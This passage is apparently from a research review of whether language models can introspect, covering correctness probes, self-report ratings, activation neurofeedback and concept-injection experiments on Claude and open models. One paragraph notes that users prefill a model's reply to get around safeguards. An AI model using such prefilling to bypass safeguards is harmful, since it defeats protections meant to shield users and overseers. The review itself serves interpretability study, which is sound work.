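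Even information that comes from the model may not be about whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something. A model that has never come across Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and the city often occur together. The second error uses the same strong association that would give the right answer to a question about where he studied.

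The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the person's name and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. An error counted as association-driven if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others. A probe on the last token distinguished correct answers from the other errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63.

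A score of 0.69 is above chance, so the probe may measure something besides recall. But a probe that mainly measures recall will score well on a typical dataset, where most errors come from missing knowledge, and will miss confident errors about well-known people and places.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, suggests that the probe could also be following the model's own judgment of its answer. Models tend to endorse right answers and reject wrong ones, so Lu looked for exceptions in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. He recorded the activation at the end of each answer and then asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. He kept only answers that the model judged correct or incorrect with a probability of at least 70 percent.

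If the model rejects a right answer and endorses a wrong one, a probe for truth should score the right answer higher, while a probe for the model's opinion should score the wrong one higher. Lu computed a difference-of-means direction from right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgments. He computed it on mathematics questions and tested it on questions about films, then did the reverse. In all eight comparisons, the wrong answers that the model endorsed scored higher than the right answers it rejected.

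This looks more like evidence of self-monitoring, since the probes seem to pick up the model's assessment of its answer. But the conflicts are a selected set, and the model's later judgment might depend on how plausible the answer looks. An activation that encodes plausibility would then predict the judgment without representing it. Lu found that the pattern remained after correcting for the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation.

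### Other models as predictors

If a model has privileged access to its own correctness, it should predict that correctness better than other models can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by fine-tuning whole models instead of fitting probes. They gave the predictor MMLU questions, either alone or with the answer.

| Whose answers | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
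|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy. Llama predicted from the question whether its own answer would be right with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted the same for Llama's answers with 78.2 percent. Those accuracies are not very informative, because Llama gets 78.3 percent of MMLU right, so always guessing that Llama is right would do as well. The AUROCs are more useful. They show no advantage for Llama in predicting itself and a small one for Qwen, but Qwen also predicts Llama slightly better than Llama does, so it may be the better predictor overall.

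The pattern was clearer without fine-tuning. Among five smaller models that judged one another's answers, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, though it predicted its own answers less accurately than those of the other four.

### Why agreement between models can hide an advantage

Ashuach and colleagues point out that such comparisons could miss privileged access, because models tend to get the same questions right.

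Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions. A predictor that predicts A will be right exactly when B is right will be correct on those 800, so it scores 80 percent with no access to A. Now suppose a probe on A's own activations is correct on 680 of the 800 and on 120 of the other 200. It also scores 80 percent, but on the 200 questions where only one model is right, the probe is correct 60 percent of the time and the predictor based on B is always wrong.

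The researchers therefore scored probes separately on disagreements. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with three datasets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). Each model read only the question. To predict whether a target model would answer correctly, the researchers trained separate linear probes on activations from the target itself, each of the other two models, and an embedding model. They trained the probes on all questions, since a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict the peer's result and reverse it.

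The models agreed on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, probes of a model's own activations did no better than the best outside probe, except for a small advantage for Gemma on factual questions. On questions where the models disagreed, probes of a model's own activations had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but none in mathematics. More flexible probes gave the same pattern.

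The factual advantage is usually quoted as about 5 percent, which is a share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, not a difference of 5 points. In a later run that added the larger Qwen3-32B to the comparison, the self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, and seven of the nine differences remained significant. Qwen3-32B also had a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

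Those figures also imply that the self-probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets. Some were barely better than chance on the questions where private knowledge would matter most.

Testing on disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any signal in B's activations that predicts B's success now predicts A's failure. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, so the larger drop in the peers' scores suggests that the target has private information. But this reversal could also produce a larger drop. It would still require a model-specific signal in at least one of the two models, so the result is evidence that such signals exist, but weaker evidence of how strong they are. A better test would add the target's activations to the best outside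 predictor and measure the improvement on all questions.

Two further results suggest where the signal comes from. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with the model recalling stored facts. When each question was reduced to its names and nouns, probes on the target's activations kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on factual questions but fell to chance on GSM1K's school math problems. Much of the signal on factual questions therefore depends on how familiar the subject is. The difficulty of the math problems lies in the structure of the calculation, which any competent reader of the problem can assess.

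### What holds for facts and for mathematics

| Claim | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Yes, though much of the signal reflects familiarity and recall | Yes, and strongly once the model has reached an answer |
| Used | Not shown | Not shown; the stopping experiment used the probe, not the model |
| Private | Probably, but the advantage is small | No advantage found before the model starts solving |
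| Second-order | Not shown | Not shown |
| Reported | Not tested by these probes | Not tested by these probes |

The factual result is the better candidate for introspection, because what a model has memorized is a fact about that model. But even if an activation differs depending on whether a lookup succeeded, it may not represent that success.

In one of the two main experiments on mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues compared models before any of them had begun to solve the problem. In the other, Zhang and colleagues probed models after they had reached an answer, when a model might have information about how its own calculation went, but did not compare these probes with probes of other models. If a second model read the same reasoning and its activations predicted correctness just as well, private knowledge would not be needed to explain the original probe's success. If its activations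 predicted correctness less well, even when the second model was better at mathematics, the evidence for privileged access in mathematics would be stronger than it is now.

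## Comparing the probe's reading with the model's own report

Most of the studies so far measured a state without asking the model about it. Some researchers read a state with a probe, ask the model about the same state, and compare the results. A match seems to be some evidence of introspection, because the probe does not rely on what the model writes, but the reading and the answer may match only because both depend on the same conversation. Asking the question may also change the state.

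### Rating happiness from 0 to 9

Psychologists often ask people to rate their mood on a numeric scale. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tried this with small open models, mainly Llama 3.2 3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the user's messages in 40 conversations of ten turns each, on everyday topics such as meal planning and sleep. After every turn, Martorell asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9. Each question went into a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

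The probes were directions that separate pairs of opposites, such as "sad" and "happy". Each score was an average over the model's last response and a few neighboring layers. The ratings needed some processing too, because the models kept answering with the same few digits. Martorell therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits:

rating = Σ_i i · P(i)

Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.1, 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.3. The rating is 7.1. If 5 and 8 swap probabilities, the most likely digit is still 7, but the rating falls to 6.5.

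In Llama 3.2 3B, these ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe scores. The agreement was much closer for some concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, where a rising curve fitted to the probe scores explained up to about 93 percent of the variance in the ratings. Steering the model along a probe's direction also moved the rating as expected. Martorell concluded that numeric self-reports were a viable complement to probes.

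The revised version, *Don't Ask* (2026), comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 100 ten-turn conversations for each, and read the probes both before and after the rating question. Among the significant positive associations, probe readings explained only about 2.0 percent of the variance in the ratings when taken before the question, compared with 13.6 percent when taken after it (correlations of about 0.14 and 0.37).

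The original study had also read the probes before the question, so the timing can't explain why the results changed. One possible explanation is drift. If the probe's happiness scores and the model's ratings both rise over ten turns, they will correlate across all turns, even if happier conversations don't get higher ratings than less happy ones at the same turn. The original study's most impressive figure also came from a single model. The revised conclusion is that researchers should use a self-report to measure a state only if they have shown that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

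### What asking does to the state

Asking any rating question shifted the probe scores by a median of about 3.1 standard deviations from the reading without the question. On a bell curve, a shift of that size would move an average score above 99.9 percent of the others.

A large shift in the scores would not by itself make the ratings useless. If the question raised every score by the same amount, the same conversations would still have the highest scores, and the ratings would correlate equally well with the scores before and after the question. The two correlations differ, so the question probably also changes which conversations have high scores.

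The probe's reading agrees better with the model's rating when it is taken after the question, but part of that improvement may be trivial. The later reading comes from the same pass through the network that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to write, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. Probes for a model's final answer have a similar problem when researchers read them just before the answer appears.

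Asking a language model about its internal state can change that state, just as asking a person about a feeling can change the feeling. But the question cannot alter the activations stored from earlier tokens, so the model could in principle use them to report the state it was in before the question. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that models do this.

### Whether the rating describes the right state

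A probe and a rating can correlate without any connection between them inside the model. Suppose each correlates at 0.6 with how friendly the user is, and nothing else links them. They will then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is about as high as the correlation found after the question.

Steering helps rule this out because it changes the activations but not the user's messages. It moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. The ratings therefore depend on something inside the models.

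However, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases, close to the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. A model's happiness rating may therefore depend on its internal state but still be a poor guide to the state that the happiness probe measures.

The models' ratings of different concepts seem to partly reflect something more general. Ratings of different concepts at the same turn had an average correlation of 0.23, whereas the probe scores had a slightly negative correlation before the question and almost none after it. Overlap between the probes explained only about 11 percent of the variation in how strongly ratings followed the probes for other concepts. The models may mostly be rating how well the conversation is going.

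Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate the user and, in the third person, "the assistant". Across the four concepts, the models' self-ratings had associations of 0.27 to 0.38 with their ratings of the user and 0.31 to 0.44 with their ratings of the assistant. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user than to the rating of the assistant. If the self-ratings were based on the model's own internal state, they should be more distinct from the ratings of the user.

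Larger models did somewhat better in this respect, and their ratings of different concepts were more distinct. But the rating for a given concept did not track that concept's probe any more specifically in larger models.

Some of the mismatch between probe and report may come from the probes, since emotion probes can respond to the feelings of any character in a text. Martorell and Bianchi defend their probes by showing that steering along them changes the models' writing in the expected way. However, they tested only one wording per concept, used compressed models, and did not let the models reason before answering. The results are a good reason to distrust quick numeric ratings from models of this size, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of report.

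### Teaching a model to label its own activations

It is unclear what "happy" should mean when a language model applies it to itself. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) avoided such words by teaching models a label through examples. The method comes from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to change it.

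Li and colleagues used sentences in which someone describes their own behavior, some of it morally wrong. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence at one layer, and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction w:

label = 1 if w · mean(h) > threshold, otherwise 0

They then showed the model a series of labeled sentences and asked it to label a new one. They did not explain in the prompt what the labels meant.

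For some tests, w came from a probe that separated moral from immoral sentences, and for others it was a principal component of the activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and most have no obvious meaning.

Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples, but stayed well below a theoretical upper bound. It learned the moral direction fastest, followed by the principal components that explain the most variation. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor their activations along a limited set of directions, which they call a "metacognitive space".

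This conclusion assumes that the model needs some special access to its activations to work out the labels. But the moral labels are easy to guess from the sentences. A model could learn that one label goes with wrongdoing and classify the new sentence accordingly, as any reader might.

Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction has no moral meaning, but it still gives every sentence a label that depends on the model's activations. A model that could read its activations along any direction should be able to learn these labels. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on them fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results.

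The control for the principal components was different. It used probes trained on the average of each sentence's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The probes were trained on as many examples as the model had received in its prompt, and they predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. A high score on this task therefore does not require access to the activations of any layer.

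The shuffled-label result is less decisive than the result with embeddings. A direction learned from shuffled labels may explain very little of the variation in the activations, and Li and colleagues had already found such directions hard to learn. A model with limited access to its own states might fail for that reason. Together, the two controls show that the original success is poor evidence of introspection, but not that the models have no access to their own states.

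### Reporting the strength of a belief

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a state that seems harder to guess from the text. The researchers told models something false, for example that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. While a model reasons about this, its activations may encode both Paris and New York. The researchers call these representations beliefs, in the sense that they guide the answer.

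To measure a belief's strength, they took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted each one into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, the activation counted as encoding Paris. The belief's dominance is the share of activations that do so:

dominance of b = activations that encode b / activations tested

If 300 of 1,000 activations produce a mention of Paris, its dominance is 0.3.

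The difference in dominance between the two answers predicted the model's final choice in 90 percent of cases, compared with 73.6 percent for the logit lens and 72.8 percent for counting mentions in the reasoning. Adding an activation that encoded the unchosen answer changed the final choice in 28 percent of cases, and in 19 percent when the researchers forced the model to repeat its original reasoning word for word. The activations therefore influence the choice by a route other than the text.

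The researchers then tested whether models could report dominance. They sorted the values into low, middle and high, and gave each model 30 example questions labeled with their levels. The prompt described the level as a score for the activation of the model's "brain". The model had to give the level for new questions, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same levels from input embeddings alone. Their probes received only two names, such as "France" and "New York", or "Paris" and "New York".

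| Model, and answer whose dominance it reports | Model | Probe: subject and false answer | Probe: true and false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% | 48% |

Using only two names, the probes matched or beat the model, without access to the claim or its supposed source. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect simple properties such as how common a name is. The probes had an advantage because they learned from many more questions than the 30 in the model's prompt. The comparison therefore shows that the names contain the necessary information, but it doesn't show that 30 examples are enough to learn how to extract it.

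The dominance values came from an earlier run, in which the model reasoned about the question. In the reporting test, the model had to output a level without writing any such reasoning, so the state it was supposed to report had not yet arisen in that run. The task is therefore closer to predicting one's own behavior than to monitoring a current state.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found some evidence of private information. On 356 questions where the two models' dominance values diverged, each model predicted its own levels better than the other model's. This can't be explained by one model's levels being easier to predict, because both models should then have done better on that model's levels. Singh and colleagues tested their probes on the full set of questions, so their result does not explain the advantage on these 356.

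The interventions suggest that the report depends on the activations. When the researchers injected an activation that encoded the false answer, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high 47 percent of the time, up from 17 percent. The text was the same in both conditions. Across both models, such injections moved the reported level by an average of 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for an activation that encoded something unrelated.

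But Gemma might estimate the level from the names in the prompt, much as the embedding probes do. Injecting New York would then make New York more prominent in that calculation and raise the estimate, even if nothing in Gemma represented how strongly it believes the claim. Singh and colleagues make this objection, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could explain the shift. They add that they chose the injected activation using the same measure that defines the levels, so the intervention and the measurement are not independent.

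They also looked for signs of monitoring in how Llama handles conflict. When they told it to trust the user, it adopted the false answer in 39 percent of cases with little conflict between the two beliefs and 53 percent of cases with a lot. When they told it to trust its own knowledge, the figure fell from 11 percent with little conflict to 7 percent with a lot. Llama therefore followed the instruction more closely when both answers were strong. They suggest that it may track the conflict and respond to it. A simpler explanation is that an instruction has more influence when two answers are evenly matched.

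### Changing a state without changing the text

Neurofeedback is mainly used to train people to control their brain activity, and Li and colleagues also tested whether models could control their activations. They showed models labeled sentences and asked them to imitate one of the labels. When the models wrote their own sentences, their activations moved in the requested direction, most strongly along the moral direction. But a model can shift its activations this way by writing a kind or a cruel sentence. The control was also imprecise. Prompts that targeted a leading principal component usually moved that component less than prompts that targeted other directions did.

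In a stricter version, Li and colleagues supplied the sentence themselves, so the model could affect only how it processed the words. The effects were much smaller but still present. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that the examples still show the model what to aim for. The model might prepare a kind sentence of its own, and traces of that plan might remain in its activations while it processes the supplied one.

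Aoki and colleagues therefore required strict privileged access, meaning that the model's internal states encode a quantity that an observer with only the model's inputs and outputs cannot work out. They told models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score, without saying what the score measured. Unlike an instruction to think about a particular word, a score alone does not indicate what to change.

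The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. In one group of sessions, the score was 100p, where p is the probe's probability for the positive class. In another it was 100 − 100p, and in a third it was random. A model that controlled its activations would raise p in the first group and lower it in the second.

On the sentiment sentences at the middle layer, p instead rose in all three groups, including the one with random scores. The researchers compared the first two groups across four models, three datasets and five layers, using both the probe and the model's own judgment of the sentence. The difference was significant and in the expected direction in 45 of the 120 comparisons. All the effects were small, with standardized differences below 0.5. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and Qwen3-32B for only 6.

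The 45 significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, but control may not be the cause. If p tends to rise anyway, the model will see rising scores in sessions that reward a high p and falling scores in sessions that reward a low p. Rising scores are good news, which might make the activations more positive. This explanation is consistent with sentiment producing 24 of the significant results, but it fits the results for truth less well.

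In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using 42 scores, most with no obvious connection to the meaning of the text. In one experiment, models wrote their own sentences and received a score after each. By the twentieth turn, Gemma 4 31B had moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. But the two models could also move scores computed from other models' activations by similar amounts. They had apparently learned from the feedback which sentences scored well, which a model can do without access to its own activations.

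Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence and asked ten models to raise or lower the score. Seven showed no control. For the other three, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B, the gap between the scores under the two instructions was up to 2 points larger than with random feedback. The effect is tiny, but the choice of sentence can't explain it. The instruction and the past scores change how these models process the same words. The researchers leave open whether this amounts to introspection, and the effect does not require the model to represent what it is changing.

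### Reports that follow a correlated signal

A report can be accurate and depend on the model's internal states, yet depend on the wrong one. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that accurate reports of internal signals could rely on correlated information instead of the signal they were supposed to describe. Training on interventions reduced the problem.

A made-up case shows why such training should help. Suppose researchers train a model to report signal A, and another signal, B, has the same value as A in 90 percent of the examples. A model that reports B instead will be right 90 percent of the time. The researchers then set A at random in half of the examples and leave B alone. B matches A only 50 percent of the time in that half, so a model that reports B is right in 70 percent of all examples. Training therefore favors reporting A much more strongly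 than before.

Researchers can also use the same intervention as a test. If they change A and the report does not change with it, the report was probably based on something else. But success after such training shows only that a model can learn to report A, not that it could do so before, since the training may have created a mechanism for that one task.

Examples in the prompt can also make a model's report diverge from its internal state. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, intervened on affect-like states in three open models and varied the examples that came before the question. When the examples belonged to a different intervention, the models' reports shifted toward the answers in those examples. Stating which mechanism the question was about reduced the effect. Konrad therefore recommends holding the intervention fixed, changing the examples, and checking that the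 report stays the same.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between a probe's reading and a model's report is informative only if the two could have disagreed. If the text determines both, a high correlation may show only that the probe and the model respond to the same words. Like a probe's reading, a report therefore needs to be compared with the best prediction from the text, preferably in cases where that prediction is wrong.

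Researchers also have to steer related states while the text stays fixed, because a report that responds to all of them does not measure any one in particular. In the happiness example, steering toward happiness should raise the happiness rating more than the interest rating, and steering toward interest should do the reverse. Showing only that steering toward happiness raises the happiness rating would be weaker evidence.

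Because the question itself has a disruptive effect, a further test is needed. Researchers could adapt the design that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used for concept injection. They would add the happiness direction only during an earlier turn, keep the text fixed, and then ask how happy the model was during that turn. If the happiness rating still followed this intervention, and followed it more closely than it followed interventions on interest or focus, the model would be using information about its state before the question. This would support the claim that the model reports its earlier state, but the report could still come from an ordinary calculation about the conversation.

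When a probe and a report disagree, the probe may be wrong, or the model may be unable to put the state into words. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a case where neither explanation fits well. Researchers injected a pain state that changed a model's behavior, and probes could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. But when the researchers simply asked the model about its state, none of their methods produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

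## Planting a concept in the activations and asking the model whether it notices

When researchers compare a probe with a self-report, they don't know the model's true internal state. With concept injection, they at least know what they changed and when, and a model's report of the change can't have come from the conversation.

Lindsey introduced this test in 2025 with experiments on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and on "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. Three of the four experiments inject concepts, and the fourth only records a model's activations while it writes.

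### Reporting an injected thought

Researchers tell the model in a prompt that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes". Each vector is the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" that word, minus the average activation for 100 other words. Lindsey injected a vector into the model's activations from just before the words "Trial 1" in the prompt until the end of the answer. Each combination of model, layer and injection strength had 50 trials.

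Without an injection, none of the models Anthropic had released reported a thought in 100 trials. With an injection, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. To succeed, a model had to answer coherently, say that it detected something, and only then name the concept or something close to it. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers.

The model needs to report the injection before it writes about the concept, because a concept vector also makes it more likely to talk about that concept. A model that only noticed its own odd text would fail Lindsey's internality criterion. In one example, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 began its answer with "I notice what appears to be an injected thought". It had not yet written anything unusual, so it must have relied on its activations. It then connected the thought with loudness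 and shouting.

The grader's instructions were slightly looser than this and also allowed answers that mention the thought and the concept together, such as "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" volcanoes. Some of the successes may therefore be no better than Lindsey's "love" example, in which the model says a word without first recognizing the thought.

The 20 percent success rate comes from 10 successes in 50 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent. Choosing the best of many layers and strengths also inflates the 20 percent figure somewhat. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3 percent. The difference between the success rate and the false positive rate is still too large to be luck.

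But a model with these rates would be a poor detector. Suppose researchers inject a concept on 100 of 200 trials, and the model says "yes" on 20 of those and "no" on the other 180 trials. It is right on 120 trials, or 60 percent, where guessing would average 50 percent. Every "yes" is right, so a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection. But 80 of the 180 "no" answers are wrong, so a "no" only lowers the chance of an injection from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

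### What else could produce a "yes"

An injected vector might simply make a model more agreeable or less sure of itself. Lindsey therefore varied both the question and the vector.

| Injected vector | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, strength 2 | 20 unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment | No increase in "yes" |
| Concept | The usual one, but if the model detects nothing, it should talk about a concept of its choice | 18% detection in 50 trials |
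| Random, as long as a concept vector at strength 8 | The usual one | Detection in 9 of 100 trials |
| Negative of a concept vector, strength 4 | The usual one | Detection about as often as with concept vectors |
| Concept, strength 2 | "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no mention of injection | "Yes" rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested the concept |

The answers to the unrelated questions are evidence against the idea that planting a concept makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. The second variant tests whether the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the concept. In this variant, the model could talk about the concept whether or not it claimed to detect a thought, and the detection rate hardly changed.

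Vector length does not explain the result either, because random vectors four times as long as the concept vectors at strength 2 were less effective. Opus 4.1 also noticed the negative vectors, which point away from a concept and have no obvious meaning. The words it named in response, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects it made them up. A model may thus be able to detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that large open models also detect injections but often name the wrong concept.

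These controls don't show what models are responding to when they detect an injection. Singh and colleagues, for instance, found that models can't reliably distinguish an injection from a manipulated input.

### How the reports fail

Even Opus 4.1 fails on about four trials in five. At low injection strengths, it usually denies detecting anything. Sometimes the concept still influences the denial. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting an injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey points out that a model might detect an injection but not report it, for instance because of an impulse to refuse.

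At high strengths, the injected concept dominates the output. Injecting "dust" produced a remark about a faint speck of dust, as if the model could see one, and injecting "vegetables" produced the statement that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". At still higher strengths, the text is often garbled. When the injection is in a later layer, the model may notice the concept only after it has affected the text. In one answer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", stopped at the odd word and changed its answer to yes. The grading rules are meant to exclude answers like this, in which the model infers the injection from what it has already written.

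Some concepts are easier to detect than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success with famous people, countries, objects and verbs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on the open model Gemma 3 27B. The model detected the injection in an average of 38.2 percent of trials, but it detected 55 of the concepts at least 90 percent of the time and 63 never. If Claude's results are similarly uneven, its 20 percent detection rate is not close to the rate for most individual concepts.

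Even a successful report may be partly invented. Opus 4.1 described the capital-letters vector as "overly intense", and some of its other answers described emotional reactions to the injection. Lindsey can verify only that the model noticed something and named the right concept. The other details may be embellishment, perhaps encouraged by the prompt's references to thoughts and minds.

Introspection may improve with capability, since Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were also the most capable models in the study, but capability and introspection were not strongly related among the other models. Some older production models were reluctant to take part and did better in their helpful-only versions, so a low score may reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself. But some helpful-only models often reported a planted concept when there was none. The base models Lindsey tested also had fairly high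 false-positive rates, and none had more correct detections than false ones.

### Naming the concept in newer models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adapted this experiment for later models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, then looked at which word it would name next. Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant", which was also one of the two words that the helpful-only Opus 4 named most often in Lindsey's false positives.

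The Jacobian lens showed "elephant" in the activations even earlier, while the model was processing the question. The researchers suspected that the model fills in the blank with whatever is prominent at that point. To test this, they injected the lens's direction for another word, such as "lightning", into the user's turn only. The model named the injected concept in most trials, and the injection did not make it say the word elsewhere in its answer.

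The majority in the newer experiment and the earlier 20 percent measure different things. Lindsey's models had to notice the injection before they named the concept. In the newer experiment, the researchers had already written the claim of detection, so the model only had to supply a name. Lindsey considers naming the less surprising part, since steered models tend to talk about the injected concept anyway. The newer experiment does show that a concept can stay in the stored activations without affecting the text until a question elicits it.

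The researchers also tested which part of a concept vector the model's report depends on. They made vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into a combination of up to 16 directions from the Jacobian lens and a remainder. Each lens direction makes the model more disposed to say a particular word. The combination accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but when both parts were scaled to the same size, it produced correct reports nearly as often as the lens's own directions did. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength, and its small effect almost disappeared when the researchers kept later layers from turning it back into the lens's directions.

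This result is partly true by construction, because the Jacobian lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output. The failure of the other 93 percent is more informative, because a probe might well detect the concept there even though the model is almost unable to name it.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether the newest models also notice injections more often, because only the companies that own the most plausible candidates for introspection can run the test on them directly. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year of injection experiments and calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies now have to show that their own models are different.

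### Telling a thought from the text

Lindsey's concept vectors come from activations on text, so injecting one might make a model behave as if it had read the word for that concept. To test this, Lindsey gave the models ordinary sentences, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, only at the tokens of the sentence. In one prompt, Lindsey asked the model which word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in another, asked it to repeat the sentence.

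For the first prompt, a grader picked the word closest to the model's answer from a list of ten that included the injected one. A model succeeded only if the grader picked the injected word and the repetition matched the original, so guessing the word would succeed at most 10 percent of the time. All the models did much better than that, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was again about two thirds of the way through.

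The injection therefore does not overwrite the sentence. But when a prompt asks for a word, the model can say whatever is prominent in its activations without recognizing that word as a thought. Lindsey suggests that the two prompts may simply engage different attention heads, with one set retrieving the text from earlier layers and another retrieving the concept from later ones. The result was also fragile, since the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction "Answer immediately". Lindsey therefore treats it as proof that the ability exists, but not that it is general.

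### Disowning a word

The software behind a chatbot often lets users write the start of the model's reply, a practice called prefilling. People use it to get around safeguards, so developers train models to recover from replies that are out of character. A model that can tell its own words from prefilled ones has a practical advantage.

Lindsey again asked models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, but prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident. They could have worked this out by reconsidering the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by using stored activations from the point where they were about to reply.

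Lindsey injected the concept of bread at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often. In one case, it said it had meant the word, made up a reason, and then backed away from the reason because it was so strange. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect, so the change depends on the injected concept matching the prefilled word. Injecting the matching concept later, at the tokens of the question about intent, did not have a similar effect. The model's judgment of whether it meant the word therefore depends on activations from before the reply.

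Many models showed the effect to some degree, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed it most strongly. In Opus 4.1, injecting the concept slightly more than halfway through the network produced the strongest effect. Injecting it at two thirds of the depth, which had worked best in the other injection experiments, had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that different mechanisms are involved and finds no evidence of a general monitor that could answer any question about the model's thoughts. Several narrow circuits, each with its own use, would be enough to explain the results.

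Another explanation is that the model judges how well the word fits the sentence. Injecting the concept of bread into the activations at that sentence could make the word seem relevant, as if the sentence had mentioned a bakery, even though the model can still copy the sentence correctly. The model would then accept "bread" without using any record of what it had intended. One could test this by attributing the same one-word answer to another character and asking the model whether that character meant to say it. If the injection changed this judgment just as much, the mechanism would not be specific to the model's own intentions. Lindsey leaves open whether models tie internal states to the assistant specifically or treat them like those of anyone else in the conversation.

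### Keeping a word in mind while writing

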